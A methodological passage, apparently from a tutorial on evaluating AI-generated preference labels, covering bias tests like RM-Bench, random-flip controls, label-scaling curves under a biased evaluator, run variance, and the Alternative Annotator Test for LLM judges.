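Researchers who suspect a particular bias can build response pairs that isolate it, as RM-Bench does for style. Its correct and incorrect responses can differ by as little as one word that introduces a factual error, and each pair comes in versions where the correct response has better, equal or worse style. A reward model is relying on style if its accuracy falls sharply when the correct response has the plainer style.

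Researchers could test the suspected preference for direct answers in the same way, by adding an unnecessary clarifying question to some answers and removing a necessary one from others. They should run the test on the labeler, the learner and the evaluator. If all three prefer the version without the question even when the question is necessary, the evaluator will reward the learner for repeating the labeler's mistake. If only the labeler and the learner prefer it, the evaluator can detect the mistake.

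#### Random flips at the same agreement rate

The student trained on OPT-125M's labels scored far higher than the one in Tao and Li's random-flip control, so OPT-125M's labels aren't just human labels with random errors. The control doesn't show whether the errors were harmless or the gold model shared them, because either would raise the student's score. Repeating the comparison with expert judges would help, because the lead over random flips should shrink if the gold model shared the errors and stay about as large if they were harmless.

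#### More labels

More labels reduce random errors but not systematic ones, so researchers can also compare learners as the datasets grow. In the earlier example, the AI labeler chooses by quality plus half of length, while people choose by quality but less consistently. The table compares the true accuracies from that example with the scores that an evaluator would give if it used the AI labeler's rule without random flips.

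| Number of labels | True accuracy: AI / human labels | Biased evaluator's score: AI / human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.0% / 57.5% | 68.2% / 56.7% |
| 1,000 | 79.6% / 70.7% | 85.4% / 68.2% |
| 10,000 | 84.5% / 87.5% | 95.1% / 80.9% |
| 100,000 | 85.2% / 95.8% | 98.4% / 84.7% |
| Unlimited | 85.2% / 100% | 100% / 85.2% |

The biased evaluator scores the AI-trained learner higher at every size, which hides the crossing point, so a rising curve doesn't show that the labels are good. Researchers have to measure the curve on trusted answers. A plateau on those answers can be a sign of systematic error, but noise in the test labels or a model that is too small can also cause one, so researchers should check whether a learner trained on human labels gets past it.

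#### Several runs

Repeating an experiment shows whether a gain is larger than chance variation between runs. On a single random split of the data, Tao and Li found that AI labels beat human labels at all five values of β they tried, by 0.21 to 0.47. But the average lead over their five new splits was too small to distinguish from chance. The result also depended on which small model supplied the labels. The OPT-1.3B student scored 4.55 with labels from GPT-Neo-125M and 4.87 with labels from Pythia-160M, compared with 4.63 with human labels.

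Afzali and colleagues report variation across three separate parts of the test set, but not across training runs. For OPT-13B trained with DPO on HH-RLHF, the model trained on human labels scored 56.9% (standard deviation 4.4 points), and the model trained on weighted AI labels scored 60.8% (standard deviation 3.0 points). If the two sets of scores varied independently, the gap would be about 1.3 standard errors. Comparing the two models on the same prompts would be more precise, and training each of them several times would also show how much the scores vary by chance between runs. Neither change would remove a bias in the evaluator, because that bias affects every run.

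### When can a model replace human annotators?

Researchers who can't afford enough human judgments can first test whether an AI judge is an acceptable substitute. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for this, in which at least three people label the same small set of examples, often 50 to 100.

The test leaves out one person at a time and checks who agrees better with the remaining people, the AI or the person left out. The AI gets a point for each example on which it does at least as well, and so does the person, so both get a point for a tie. Let ρ<sub>AI</sub> and ρ<sub>person</sub> be their shares of possible points. The AI beats that person if the data reject

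$$\rho_{\text{AI}} \le \rho_{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$$

Here ε is an allowance for the AI's lower cost, not a noise rate. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the AI would replace experts and 0.1 when it would replace crowdworkers. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the people after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Suppose the AI does better than one crowdworker on 22 of 100 pairs, the crowdworker does better on 18, and they tie on 60. Counting ties for both, their shares are 0.82 and 0.78. The difference of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.063. If ε is 0.1, the test statistic is (0.04 + 0.1)/0.063 = 2.2, which is enough for the AI to beat this person before the correction, but if ε is zero, it falls to 0.6, which isn't enough. The result can depend on how much accuracy researchers are willing to trade for cheaper judgments.

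An AI passes if it agrees with people about as well as another person does, allowing for cost, but its mistakes may still differ from theirs. GPT-4 might well have passed in AlpacaFarm, where it matched the majority of three people almost as often as a fourth person did. But its disagreements were more likely than a person's to recur on the same pair, so a learner trained on its labels could pick them up, and a GPT-4 judge could then reward them. Before using a judge to compare learners, researchers should run the test on those learners' responses and check whether the judge's mistakes favor one of them.
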